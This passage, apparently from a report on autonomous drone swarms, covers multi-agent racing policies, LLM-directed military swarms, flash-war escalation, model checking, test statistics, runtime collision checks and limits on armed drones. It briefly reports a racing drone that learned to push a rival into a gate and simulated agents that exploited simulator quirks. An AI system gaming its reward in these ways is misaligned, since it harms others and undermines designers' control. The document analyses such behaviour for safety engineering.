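Later work has flown competitively trained policies on real aircraft. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained two quadcopters to race each other in simulation, then flew the policies on real drones without further training. The drones were rewarded mainly for passing gates and completing laps, with more for doing so first. They learned to overtake and block, though neither was rewarded, and to slow down once their opponent had crashed. In one real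 race, the leading drone flew wide into a gate and forced its rival into the frame. In hindsight, the manoeuvre is consistent with the reward, which penalised a drone for its own crash but not for causing another's.

### Why unfamiliar partners cause trouble

Agents that train together adapt to each other's behaviour. Suppose two drones learn to avoid head-on collisions by both turning right, while another pair, trained separately with the same reward, learns to turn left. Each pair avoids collisions, but if a drone from the first pair meets one from the second, both move to the same side and collide. A tester who examined either policy alone would find no fault.

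This could happen within one swarm if an operator replaced lost drones with others whose policy came from a later training run. It could also happen when a drone is damaged, since its neighbours may never have trained with one that responds late or flies crookedly.

The races provide some evidence, although they involved opponents rather than teammates. Pasumarti and colleagues raced their competitively trained policy against others that it had not trained with. One of these had adapted badly to real flight and consistently lost to the other opponents, but all three of its races against the competitively trained policy ended in draws because of crashes. The competitively trained policy crashed twice while clearly ahead, and once near the start as both drones rushed for the same gate. It had learned to race a competent opponent and had not encountered behaviour like the weaker drone's in training.

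Three races are too few to estimate a crash rate, but simulations show a similar pattern. On one track, the policy won all 50 races against one opponent but only 62% of its races against another. Its losses often occurred because the opponent hit it or flew erratically. Pasumarti and colleagues conclude that a policy's performance against new opponents is hard to predict. They expect more varied training and adaptation during flight to help, but tested neither.

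### Trained drones in 2025 and 2026

Trained policies flown on real drones have mostly controlled one or two drones at a time. In *CrazyMARL* (2025), two quadcopters carried a load on cables, each running the same policy on board, with no coordinator and no messages between them. In a wind of 3.5 metres per second, the policy's position-holding error rose only from 6.4 to 7.7 centimetres. However, a motion-capture system supplied the positions of the load and the other drone, which an outdoor swarm would have to measure for itself. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used one real drone to chase a simulated one in an indoor arena.

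In *Calibrate Once, Fly Any Team*, Mednikov and Gal (2026) used simulation to train policies for larger teams, of 3 to 18 drones, on four tasks, such as circling or spreading out into a formation. Training in a detailed simulator led to more crashes as teams grew, so Mednikov and Gal used a simple one that models each drone as a moving point. Policies trained this way usually over-correct, because a real drone takes time to tilt before it changes course, so they added a correction learned from flights of one drone at a time in the detailed simulator. The corrected policies performed better than the uncorrected ones in all 24 combinations of task and team size.

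The researchers also ran this test in the detailed simulator, so the results do not establish how the policies would perform in real air. The correction also leaves out the downdraught from other drones, because the researchers collected its data from drones flying alone. Because they trained a separate policy for each team size, the results give little evidence of how a team of 12 would fly after losing three members.

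### Swarms directed by language models

Large language models could also direct drones, and the risk depends on which decisions the models make. In January 2026, the Pentagon launched a $100 million contest for software that lets one person command a mixed fleet. The organisers want commanders to use "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities", according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge*.

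OpenAI's model would only translate spoken orders into digital instructions and would not operate the swarm or choose targets, according to people quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026). The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports that several defence officials wanted this limit on generative AI in general. In November the Pentagon announced that it had advanced the programme (Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026), but progress in the competition does not establish how the swarms perform in flight.

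A model that only translates orders can still cause harm. If a commander orders the swarm to search both river banks but avoid the school, and the translation leaves out the school, every drone receives the same faulty order. The commander could catch this by checking the translated order before launch. After the link fails, the model is no longer used, and the swarm is as predictable as its other software.

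Other systems give the model more to do. Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control* reports that Fury, from the US company Scout AI, assigns tasks to ground vehicles and drones in natural language and changes the plan during the mission. In company footage described by NextGen Defense, drones search for a target, then one attacks it and another keeps watch. This is a developer's demonstration, not an independent test. Because one program assigns the tasks, Fury is closer to hierarchical coordination than to a swarm in the strict sense. Its plans are harder to predict than a translated order because nobody can check a plan before launch if the model hasn't written it yet. Onboard checks could reject some dangerous plans.

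### Less predictable, or only harder to inspect?

In 2018 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, called reinforcement-learning systems "particularly unpredictable" and unsuited to complex real-world deployment. The racing drones show that such systems can now fly well in a controlled hall, but not whether they are less predictable than hand-written rules.

A trained policy that has stopped learning is a fixed rule, and designers can run it in simulation as often as they like. Reynolds also had to simulate his hand-written flocking rules, so weak emergence does not come from the neural network. Replacing the network with readable rules would not remove it.

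However, hand-written rules sometimes allow designers to predict behaviour without a simulation. The consensus rule, for example, has a formula for the delay at which agreement fails. Pasumarti and colleagues' racing policy turns 42 input numbers into four outputs using roughly 450,000 adjustable weights, none of which is identified as setting the distance to keep from neighbours. Its designers can test the policy at many delays, but they cannot find the delay at which it fails by inspecting the weights.

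*Temperament Engineering* (Hunt, 2026) proposes giving operators a readable setting, such as "boldness = 0.2", that would influence how a robot weighs risk against reward. Hunt argues that people could then predict the general character of the robot's behaviour without understanding the network. The proposal would work only if the policy also responded to the setting as intended in unfamiliar conditions.

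Trained policies are probably not much less predictable than complicated hand-written rules within the range of conditions that designers have simulated, although they are harder to inspect. Outside that range they are less predictable, because designers usually have no theory of where the behaviour will change. The competitive policy's results against good opponents did not indicate that a bad opponent would make it crash. A drone's battery and payload limit the harm it can do in the same way with either kind of software.

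### When two swarms meet

Two swarms can behave unexpectedly together even if both follow simple, readable rules. Suppose that swarm A keeps $r_A$ drones at a border for every drone it counts on the other side, and swarm B keeps $r_B$. They take turns to respond:

$$a_{n+1} = r_A\, b_n, \qquad b_{n+1} = r_B\, a_{n+1}$$

Here $a_n$ and $b_n$ are the numbers of drones at the border after round $n$. Each round multiplies both numbers by $r_A r_B$, so they grow if this product is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1.

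If $r_A$ is 0.9, swarm A always sends slightly fewer drones than it sees. If its builder tests it against a copy of itself, the product of the two swarms' ratios is 0.81, and the number of drones each side sends falls. But if it meets a swarm B whose $r_B$ is 1.2, the product is 1.08 and the numbers double every nine rounds, or every 18 seconds at two seconds a round. A's builder cannot calculate this product, because a rival has no reason to reveal $r_B$.

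The Electronic Frontier Foundation overstated the difficulty when it described interactions between opposing systems as "impossible to model", because A's builder can take precautions against escalation without having B's software. If the builder sets $r_A$ to 0.5, the number of drones cannot grow unless $r_B$ is above 2. The builder could also limit A to 20 drones at the border unless a person orders more, and that limit would hold whatever B did. With either precaution, however, a more aggressive opponent could outnumber A at the border.

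Real encounters between swarms would involve movement, deception and perhaps weapons, and there is little experience of them. In one example, the Naval Postgraduate School flew two teams of ten aircraft against each other, but an arbitrator ruled on the mock kills.

### The flash-crash comparison

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, compares such encounters with automated trading. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), he describes how the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10% in minutes on 6 May 2010. According to the US financial regulator, an automated program completed a sale within 20 minutes that would normally have taken several hours. High-frequency trading programs reacted to the sale and to each other, and prices fell rapidly.

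Other investigators disputed this account. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London-based trader with manipulating the market, and independent research suggests that several causes combined. Scharre's comparison does not depend on which explanation is right. Competing firms keep their programs secret, so nobody can test them together, and the programs act too fast for people to step in. Secrecy also protects a firm from rivals, who can exploit a program whose behaviour they can predict. In the border example, B could likewise use cheap decoys to draw A's drones away from somewhere more important.

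Scharre fears that weapons could escalate a conflict in the same way, in what he calls a "flash war". In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he imagines swarms of thousands of drones on both sides, but expects this to be several decades away.

One proposal is for armed forces to build something like the circuit breakers that halt market trading when prices move too fast. Defense One (2015) reports that the regulator updated the market's breakers after the crash, and suggests that people could act as a "human circuit breaker" for weapons. People could not do this for a swarm that has lost its operators. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law points out that the crash happened in a tightly regulated market, and warns that a flash war could erupt even faster on a battlefield. Scharre objects that a market regulator can stop everyone at once, while nobody can call "time out" in a war. Each side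 can restrain its own drones, as the 20-drone limit does, but it cannot stop the other side's.

A second reply is that drones, unlike trading programs, are soon limited by range, battery and ammunition. If two swarms of 100 drones fight, and each drone carries one warhead and can fly for 20 minutes, they can make at most 200 strikes, all within reach of their launch points, before the batteries run out. Scharre partly concedes this, writing that a malfunctioning weapon could keep attacking until it ran out of ammunition. But he also warns, in a passage quoted by Gizmodo, that many weapons of the same type could fail at once. The limit on strikes would then depend on how many of those weapons a country has in the air.

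The physical limits rule out a runaway fight between drones that have already taken off, but 200 misplaced strikes could still start a war. Neither builder can test the two swarms together in advance, and the first exchange may be over before anyone understands it. Further escalation depends on whether people, or automated systems they have put in charge, launch more weapons. A rule that only a person may order the next launch would therefore give people a chance to stop the escalation even when the swarm is out of contact.

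Scharre expects competition to make such pauses hard to keep, because a side that waits may lose to one that does not. After a clash between swarms, each government might also have only its own drones' records and a few minutes to judge whether the other side had meant to attack, whereas investigators of the flash crash were still disputing its causes five years later.

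## Testing and proof before deployment

A swarm can get into far too many situations for a computer, in practice, to check them all before deployment. For example, a drone that can head north, south, east or west on a grid of 20 by 20 squares has 400 possible positions and four headings, so it has 1,600 possible states. Two such drones have about 2.6 million joint states, and ten drones have $1{,}600^{10}$, or about $10^{32}$. A computer that checked a billion of these every second would need more than three million billion years to check them all. The count would be higher still if it included height, speed, battery charge, wind and messages in transit.

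Designers therefore either prove something about a simplified model of the swarm or test a sample of its runs.

### Checking every state of a small model

In model checking, software examines every state that a system model can reach and tests a stated property in each. If the property can fail, the software returns an example run in which it fails. *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems* (Dixon, Winfield and colleagues, 2012) contrasts this with simulation and experiments, which reveal errors only in the scenarios tried.

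Researchers checked the alpha algorithm, a simple rule that keeps a group of robots together by radio. A robot moves forward while it is in contact with at least $\alpha$ others and turns round if it has fewer contacts. Once it is back in contact, it makes a random turn so that the group does not collapse in on itself.

Dixon and colleagues kept the model small by putting two or three robots on a square grid, mostly 5 to 8 squares wide, with opposite edges joined. Each robot moved one square at a time and could detect others in the eight squares around it. The property they checked was that any robot that loses contact with the others always regains it eventually.

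When all the robots moved at the same time and $\alpha$ was 1, the property held for two robots but failed for three. In one failing run, two robots travel north in single file. The third starts beside them but heads south, loses contact after one step, turns round and follows. All three move at the same speed, so it never catches up, and the front two do not react because each still has a neighbour. Neither doubling the radio range nor setting $\alpha$ to 2 fixed the problem.

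This flaw is real, and roboticists had already found it in larger groups. It can appear whenever a single link connects a robot or subgroup to the rest, and a later version of the rule was designed to overcome it. The model checker found it in a model with only 8 million states.

The result for two robots depended on an assumption about timing. If the robots moved in turn, or if one could take many steps before the other moved, two robots also failed. Dixon and colleagues had expected unequal timing to be more realistic, since real robots have no common clock. They changed their minds because the robots move at nearly the same speed and check their contacts several times per step, so two that separate will react almost together. That reasoning is sensible for their robots, but it means the two-robot group passed because of an engineering judgement. For drones with delayed messages, engineers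 could judge unequal timing to be more realistic.

When a swarm is modelled on a small grid whose opposite edges are joined, failures are more informative than passes. Dixon and colleagues proved that certain failing runs on a small grid carry over to every larger one. A pass may depend on the joined edges, because two robots moving apart in opposite directions can meet again on the far side of the grid, which would not happen in open space.

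The wording of the property also matters. Dixon and colleagues point out that with four or more robots and $\alpha = 1$, the group could split into two parts that never meet again and still satisfy the property, because every robot would have a neighbour. This did not affect their tests, which stopped at three robots, but the twelve drones that jamming split into groups of seven and five would also satisfy it.

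### Counting robots instead of tracking them

Larger swarms need a cruder model. In *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours*, Konur, Dixon and Fisher studied robots that search for food, grab it, carry it to a nest and rest, or go home if they find none. Their model records only how many robots are doing each of these five activities, not which robot is doing what. For 100 robots, this reduces about $10^{70}$ possible arrangements to 4.6 million sets of counts, before the model adds timers and energy levels.

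Konur and colleagues used this to check swarms of 100 to 500 robots. In one test, the swarm's total energy never fell more than 5% below its starting level within 10,000 seconds in any run of the model. In another, the software gave a probability of 0.59 that the energy would stay at or above its starting level from 2,000 seconds onwards.

The second figure, 0.59, covers swarms of different sizes and every chance of finding food from 0 to 100%, and the model tracks how the average number of robots in each activity changes instead of simulating chance events for each robot. The figure is therefore probably closer to the share of these settings in which a swarm breaks even than to the chance that any particular swarm will.

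The model also omits the robots' locations and how they avoid one another. It could not have predicted the traffic jams in the OFFSET exercise, because those depended on where the drones were. Konur and colleagues extended the approach in *Analysing Robot Swarm Behaviour via Probabilistic Model Checking* (2012), but according to Dixon and colleagues, that study also ignores the robots' locations.

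### Proof for swarms of every size

A swarm can lose drones in flight, and a proof for ten drones may not cover the remaining nine. In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015) look for a "cutoff", a number of robots beyond which adding more doesn't change whether a property holds. The designer then checks every swarm size up to the cutoff, and the result at the cutoff applies to all larger swarms.

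Their software tests whether three robots are a cutoff, for example, by comparing two models. One contains three robots, and the other contains two robots and a "crowd" of unknown size, for which the model records only which states are occupied, not by how many robots. If the three robots can reproduce everything relevant that the two robots and the crowd can do, larger swarms add no new behaviour. The software also checks that extra robots cannot block a step that all robots have to take together.

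Kouvaros and Lomuscio applied this method to the alpha algorithm on a 5-by-5 grid with $\alpha = 2$ to find out whether a larger swarm would avoid the flaw that Dixon and colleagues had found with three robots. The cutoff was three robots, and the property failed at that size, so it fails for every swarm of three or more robots in this model.

The search for the cutoff took about nine minutes, and checking three robots took another 15 seconds. Checking five robots took just over three minutes, even though they had $2.8 \times 10^{34}$ states, more than the ten drones had on the 20-by-20 grid. The software describes large sets of states with compact formulas instead of listing them one by one, so a huge state count does not always rule out an exhaustive check. But with seven robots the software ran out of time, so any conclusion about a swarm of 50 depended on the cutoff.

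Kouvaros and Lomuscio accept that their method covers only a small fraction of swarms. The robots must be identical and simple, and their surroundings must be finite. Kouvaros and Lomuscio had to leave out collision avoidance because the method cannot handle it. The method would need changes before it could be applied to a drone swarm with a leader, a dedicated relay or collision avoidance. Some swarms also have no cutoff, in which case the search for one may never end. The general problem is undecidable, which means that no program can solve it for every swarm.

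*A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, by Lomuscio and Pirovano, extends the approach to swarms with probabilistic behaviour, which could include lost messages. Verifying such swarms is also undecidable in general, and their procedure solves only some cases.

Without proof of a cutoff, success at several swarm sizes establishes little about the next size. The delayed consensus rule, for example, worked for 15 drones but failed for 16. In *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio give the hypothetical example of ten flying robots that hold a formation until an eleventh joins. They also study the narrower problem of finding a size from which one chosen property always holds. For the swarms they model, their procedure always finds such a size if one exists.

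Engineers can also verify a swarm in two steps. *Verifying Behaviour of Swarms of Autonomous Cyber Physical Systems* describes projects on simple robots and small groups of autonomous sea vessels in which engineers first verified the design of each vehicle, then used the combined specifications to check the group. This saves effort, but engineers still have to check the group after verifying each vehicle.

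### The statistics of clean test runs

When the software is too complicated to check exhaustively, developers can run it many times and count the failures. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Ant-Based Positionless Swarming*, by Gainer, Dixon and Hustadt, applies both methods to a simulated swarm of flying vehicles that search for a target. The second method, statistical model checking, uses random runs to estimate the probability that a property holds.

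The basic calculation is short. If a swarm fails in a share $p$ of its missions, the chance of $n$ independent runs without a failure is

$$(1-p)^n$$

A swarm that fails in 1% of runs has a chance of $0.99^{300}$, or just under 5%, of completing 300 runs without a failure, and a swarm that fails more often has an even smaller chance. A tester who sees 300 clean runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is three divided by the number of clean runs, provided there are more than about 30.

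| Independent runs without a failure | Failure rate that the runs support, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 4 | Below 53% |
| 30 | Below 10% |
| 300 | Below 1% |
| 3,000 | Below 0.1% |

The first row is close to the public flight record, such as the four successful runs at CODE's final demonstration. Even if those runs were independent and typical, a swarm that fails half the time could have produced them.

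If one failure occurs during testing, a tester needs about 470 runs instead of 300 to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%. Even a 0.1% failure rate matters for a weapon in regular use, since the chance of at least one failure over 1,000 missions would be about 63%.

The runs also have to be independent. Suppose a team flies 30 missions a day for ten days, and the weather hardly changes within a day. For failures that depend on the weather, the team has tested closer to ten conditions than 300. Ten results without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below 26%.

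### When test results stop applying

Even 3,000 independent runs provide evidence only about conditions like those tested. Random testing gives a reliable estimate of the failure rate in deployment only if those conditions occur about as often there, but an adversary looks for the worst ones. Suppose that drones collide only if one of them has a particular position error during a turn, and that this happens by chance once in 100,000 missions. A test programme of 3,000 runs would have about a 97% chance of missing it. An adversary who discovers the weakness and can create the error could cause the collision on every flight.

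Testers can search for failures with tools such as SWARMFLAWFINDER and SwarmFuzz. These tools find rare weaknesses much faster than random runs do, but a search that finds nothing does not show how often the swarm would fail.

Changing a swarm's size also changes the conditions, as Bjerknes and Winfield's estimates for wheeled robots illustrate. A swarm can shrink during a mission when drones crash, so test runs should include losses.

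Strictly speaking, a software update resets the count of clean runs to zero. If a developer argues that a small change could not have affected the group's behaviour, the claim of safety depends on that argument instead of on the tests. Jung and colleagues' two repairs, which worked separately but not together, show how such an argument can fail. Developers can repeat 3,000 simulated missions fairly cheaply after every update, but few could afford to repeat 3,000 flights.

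### The reality gap in automatic design

Most test runs without a failure will come from simulation, and their value depends on how closely the simulation matches the field. The difference between the two is called the reality gap. Automatic design can widen it, because a program that searches for the best-scoring settings also favours settings that score well only because of errors in the simulator.

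Suppose a program compares 1,000 settings for a swarm, all of which would succeed in 70% of real missions. The simulator's estimate for each setting is off by a random amount, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The estimate is fairly accurate for a typical setting, but the program picks the one with the highest score, which is the one the simulator overestimates most. That setting will typically score about 86% in simulation and still succeed in 70% of real missions.

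The evidence on automatic design is mixed. The hide-and-seek agents learned to rely on a quirk of their simulator, but the 30 outdoor drones whose settings came from an evolutionary search flocked as intended. A design chosen for its score in simulation may work in the air, but that score is probably too high.

A designer can reduce the bias by testing the winner in a second simulator that the search did not use. In the example, the winner's score would fall to about 70% if the two simulators make unrelated errors. If both leave out the downdraught from neighbouring drones, the second score will also be too high.

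Formal models can also differ from the real swarms they describe. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) criticises earlier verification work for not using simulation data to set up the formal models, and tries to connect the two. Using simulation data makes it more likely that the proof and the simulation describe the same swarm. However, an error in the simulation can then pass into the proof, so test flights are still needed to check both.

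### The AERoS process

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, set out a process for combining these kinds of evidence. They adapted it from safety guidance for machine learning because existing robot standards cover individual machines and not the behaviour of a swarm. Their example is a swarm of wheeled robots that stores and fetches jackets in a public cloakroom. They ask the developer to work through six stages, returning to earlier ones when problems appear:

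1. Identify hazards at the level of the whole swarm, such as robots blocking an important path, and describe the surroundings.
2. Turn the hazards into measurable safety requirements, for normal operation and for operation with faults.
3. Decide which conditions to test, how often to repeat each test and what to measure.
4. Design the local rules and test whether they produce the intended group behaviour.
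5. Verify the behaviour against each requirement, with a method suited to it.
6. Install the software on real robots, record where reality is expected to differ from the tests, and test again in realistic conditions.

At each stage, the developer also adds to a written argument that connects the evidence to a claim about safety.

The second stage is the most useful for the problems in earlier sections because it turns vague concerns into measurable requirements. For instance, one requirement is that fewer than 10% of the robots must be stationary away from the delivery site at any time. Another is that the number of stationary robots must rise by less than 10% if half the robots develop faults in half their wheels. Testing the second requirement could show whether faulty robots hold back healthy ones.

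The fifth stage allows for different methods because no single one suits every requirement. Abeywickrama and colleagues recommend simulation or physical tests for a faulty wheel, because its motion is hard to model formally. They prefer probabilistic model checking for assessing how long robots spend stationary.

Some of the sample numbers would be hard to verify. One requires that, when a tenth of the robots cannot communicate, high-impact collisions increase by less than 0.1% over a day. If the healthy swarm had one such collision every ten days, the permitted increase would be one extra collision in 10,000 days. Distinguishing an increase that small from chance would take tens of millions of simulated days. A developer would do better to set a maximum collision rate for the faulty swarm.

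Other requirements suit a cloakroom but not a swarm that has lost its operators. People must carry devices that reveal their location to the robots, a trained person must monitor every 5 to 20 robots, and testers must be able to shut down the whole system in an emergency. A military developer could follow the six stages but would need to replace these safeguards.

In *A Zero-Trust Approach to Autonomic Swarm Security, Resilience, and Safety*, the Abu Dhabi research institute TII calls AERoS a "good first effort", which seems fair. Abeywickrama and colleagues, who developed it, acknowledge that they have not yet published a complete worked example and that the process does not cover individual robots that learn. AERoS gives developers a good list of questions, but there is little evidence so far that swarms developed this way are safer.

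### Can anyone specify emergent behaviour?

AERoS and model checking both begin with a stated requirement, and researchers disagree about whether this can work for emergent behaviour. In 2005, Winfield, Sa and colleagues proposed using temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must always or eventually happen, to specify and possibly prove such behaviour. Kouvaros and Lomuscio go further by defining emergent behaviour as a property that holds in every swarm above some size, which makes it a requirement like any other.

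Vega and Nowzari call predicting emergence a contradiction, because the only way to know what will happen is to "press play and find out". Herd, Luck and colleagues write in *Approximate verification of swarm-based systems* (2015) that emergent phenomena, by definition, cannot be reduced to the properties of the parts. If so, it is hard to see how a designer could write a requirement against a group pattern that nobody has imagined.

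However, a requirement can describe an outcome without describing how the swarm might reach it. "No drone leaves the circle", for example, covers every way of leaving, including ways that nobody has thought of. Dixon and colleagues specified only that robots should regain contact, and the software found that one robot could chase two others forever, a failure they did not need to foresee. Similarly, a designer could easily have required that no seeker enter the shelter in the hide-and-seek game, without foreseeing that seekers would ride boxes to get in.

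The sceptics' argument is therefore stronger for patterns than for harm, though it still applies to harms that designers overlook or describe badly. For example, a team might require its drones to turn back at a boundary but not think to limit crowding along it. Testers can catch some of these oversights by looking for unusual behaviour as well as failures. They could record the alignment, spread and number of subgroups in each of 3,000 simulated missions, then watch the 20 most unusual. This method will miss any behaviour that does not occur in the simulations.

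Designers can also choose rules that are easier to prove things about. LeBlanc and colleagues proved that their discarding rule guarantees how a whole group will behave, as long as the number of liars is limited. SPIE's *Swarm Engineering* is therefore too sweeping when it claims that there is still no reliable way to guarantee a whole swarm's behaviour by directing individual drones. But the proof covers one shared value, not a whole mission. Vega and Nowzari also warn that a system with no weakly emergent behaviour is likely to be inflexible, which would be a serious drawback for drones that must adapt without their operators.

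For an armed swarm, designers should prioritise requirements that limit harm, such as a boundary, a maximum number of strikes or a minimum distance between drones. Writing these requirements takes less foresight than fully describing acceptable patterns of group behaviour, and a drone can check many of them itself in flight.

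## Limits enforced during flight

Runtime assurance adds a second, simpler program to each drone, which checks the main software's commands and overrides them when the drone is about to break a safety limit. The designer can block a short list of outcomes, such as a collision or a flight outside a boundary, and leave the swarm's behaviour otherwise unrestricted. This works even if nobody can interpret the main software's trained policy. However, each drone has to detect in time that it is close to a limit, which depends on its sensors and radio.

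### Checking where each drone could be in four seconds

Phillips, Tran and Bradley built a collision check for eight quadcopters and flew them outdoors, as they report in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*. Each drone repeats the following steps every half second:

1. It takes its satellite position and its velocity, adds a margin for error, and calculates a box containing the positions it could reach in the next four seconds on its present course. Engineers call this a reachable set.
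2. It broadcasts the box with the time of the calculation.
3. When it receives another drone's box, it checks that the box has not expired and tests whether it overlaps its own.
4. If the boxes overlap, it brakes and hovers.

The drones do not need to exchange plans or know how their neighbours' software works. But the boxes include space the drones will not enter, which can cause false alarms. A drone flying diagonally at its top speed of 10 metres per second covers 40 metres in four seconds, so its box is at least 28 metres long and wide, and the drone will never enter most of it. Two drones that would cross the same spot three seconds apart also trigger an alarm, because each box covers the whole four seconds. Calculating in shorter time steps makes the boxes tighter. In one example, two boxes overlapped when the computer had a thousandth of a second to calculate them, but not when it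 had a twentieth of a second.

The boxes can also be too small, because the calculation assumes that a drone roughly keeps its current velocity. A drone that swerves sharply may leave its box before it broadcasts the next one.

A full check takes about 500 to 520 milliseconds, including roughly 300 to 500 for broadcasting. Two drones flying straight at each other at top speed close at 20 metres per second, so they come 10 metres nearer during one check. That leaves enough room when the boxes extend far enough ahead to cover 80 metres of closing distance. But the slowest message in the second round of flights took almost 2.8 seconds, long enough for the same two drones to come 55 metres nearer. A faster processor would hardly help. Phillips and colleagues calculate that the onboard computers could handle almost 4,000 drones, but expect the radio network to overload well before that.

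On average, about 60% of the messages arrived. If losses are independent, the chance of losing five messages in a row is $0.4^5$, or about 1%, so repeated broadcasts make up for much of the loss. Phillips and colleagues use this to calculate how often a drone should broadcast, but their formula adds the broadcast delay to the available time instead of subtracting it. With a half-second delay, the formula gives a maximum interval of 1.1 seconds between messages instead of 0.9, and neither interval leaves time to brake after the fifth message. The drones broadcast every half second, so the mistake did not affect the flights.

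Under jamming, message losses are not independent. A drone that receives no boxes finds no overlaps, so the software must not treat a lack of messages as a sign of safety. The designer could have drones slow down or move apart when they have received nothing for a second or two.

Researchers tested the system by having a ground station order all the drones to the same point at the same height. The drones detected all 140 forced collisions, on average 3.2 seconds ahead, and avoided every one. If the attempts were independent, this would support a failure rate below about 2%. The attempts probably were not independent, since the researchers used the same drones, radios and manoeuvre throughout. The 140 flights of individual drones included only six flights of the whole swarm, and six successes support only a failure rate below 39%.

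This is still far better evidence than most methods have. Phillips and colleagues surveyed 330 recent conference papers that presented new methods for controlling swarms, verifying them or dividing their tasks. Only 8% included an outdoor experiment, and 1%, about three papers, flew more than three aircraft. Phillips and colleagues' own simulator modelled a perfect radio network, so it could not have shown that 40% of the messages would go missing.

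### Barriers and deadlock

In these flights, the drones hovered until the ground station signalled that it was safe to continue. A swarm without external control needs another way to resume, or it will avoid the collision and then hover until its batteries run low.

One alternative is to change the drones' commands only as much as safety requires. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems*, do this with control barrier functions, which measure how far a system is from breaking a limit. In a simple version for two drones, $d$ is the distance between them, $D_s$ is the smallest safe distance, and $h = d - D_s$ is the remaining margin. The drones must satisfy

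$$\dot{h} \geq -\gamma h$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive number that the designer chooses. The margin may shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. If $D_s$ is 5 metres and $\gamma$ is 0.5 per second, the drones may close at 20 metres per second when they are 45 metres apart, at 10 when they are 25 metres apart, and at 1 when they are 7 metres apart. At 5 metres they may not come any closer.

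Each time the main software issues a command $\hat{u}$, the safety program looks for the nearest command $u$ that satisfies the condition for every pair of drones:

$$\min_u \; \|u - \hat{u}\|^2$$

A computer can solve this problem fast enough for use in flight. The Robotarium, a laboratory where outside researchers run their own code on a group of robots, uses the method to protect its equipment. According to *Safe, Remote-Access Swarm Robotics Research on the Robotarium* (2016), the method changes a user's commands only when a collision is imminent.

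Wang and colleagues start with one calculation for the whole group, then develop a decentralised version. In the example above, each drone could apply the limit separately by keeping its speed towards the other to no more than half the permitted closing speed. The example assumes that drones can change speed instantly, but the condition for a real drone must also allow for its braking distance. Wang, Egerstedt and Ames (2017) present a version for teams of quadcopters.

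The method can leave drones stuck. If two drones that need to swap places fly straight at each other, the smallest change to each one's command is to slow down, so both slow until they are hovering about 5 metres apart. Nothing then makes either drone move sideways. A gust might free two drones, but in a narrow street each drone may be blocking several others. The resulting cluster of hovering drones is a group pattern created by the safety rule. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2016) acknowledges that deadlocked robots remain safe but cannot complete their tasks.

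A guarantee that nothing bad will happen does not ensure that the drones will do anything useful. For example, drones that never take off satisfy every limit on collisions. Designers have to establish separately that something good will eventually happen, which computer scientists call a "liveness" property.

*Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025) proposes a measure for detecting deadlock. Each robot uses it to switch on an escape manoeuvre only when necessary, while the collision limits stay in force. A fixed rule, such as always passing on the right, could also free the two drones, provided every drone in the swarm has the same rule.

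Limits can also conflict. If a drone is at the edge of its permitted area and two neighbours are approaching, there may be no command that satisfies every limit. The 2016 paper describes a remedy that brings robots back within their limits after a violation, but states that this is inadequate for some safety-critical systems. Designers should therefore decide in advance which limit a drone should break when it cannot satisfy them all. Over an empty salt flat, crossing the boundary is better than colliding, but a collision might be better if the drones are armed and flying beside a hospital.

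### Limits on area, time, weapons and targets

A Swedish demonstration shows how such limits work on an armed drone. BAE Systems Bofors made the drone, a loitering munition (a weapon that searches an area before it attacks), with software from the start-up Scaleout Systems. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, the drone searched for about 200 seconds, ranked the targets it found, flew to an armoured engineering vehicle and dropped an explosive. The mission took less than 320 seconds, and the drone did all the processing on board.

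Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that the drone relied on a map that people had drawn. People had also set the mission's parameters, including the type of vehicle to attack. The flight took place the winter before news of it spread in September 2026. It involved one drone, with a pilot ready to take over, so it provides no evidence about how a swarm would keep to such limits.

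How reliable each limit is depends on what the drone has to measure.

| Limit | What it relies on | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Estimated position and a stored boundary | False or drifting position estimates |
| Time | An onboard timer that starts at launch | A faulty timer |
| Strikes by one drone | The number of warheads it carries | Nothing, unless someone reloads it |
| Strikes by the whole swarm | A count that the drones share | Lost links |
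| Type of target | Image recognition | Mistakes and decoys |

A limit on the swarm's total number of strikes can fail if the drones lose contact with each other. Suppose twelve drones carry one warhead each, but the commander wants at most four strikes. If the drones keep a shared count and jamming splits them into groups of seven and five before the first attack, each group can make four strikes, or eight in total. If the commander instead arms only four drones before launch, the total cannot exceed four, whatever happens to the links, but the swarm loses a strike whenever one of those four crashes.

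A false navigation signal can lead drones to attack outside their permitted area without triggering an alarm. If the signal shifts every drone's position estimate equally, the boxes in Phillips and colleagues' system shift together and the collision check still works. If it shifts only one drone's estimate, neighbouring drones will avoid the wrong position and may hit that drone.

A timer that disarms the drone does not depend on navigation, so it is a useful backup for a boundary, but it is a poor replacement because it limits the area only loosely. Scaleout tested its software in another demonstration at about 20 metres per second. At that speed over the ground, a drone could be 6.4 kilometres away after 320 seconds, and a circle of that radius may include several towns.

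### Violations that no single drone can detect

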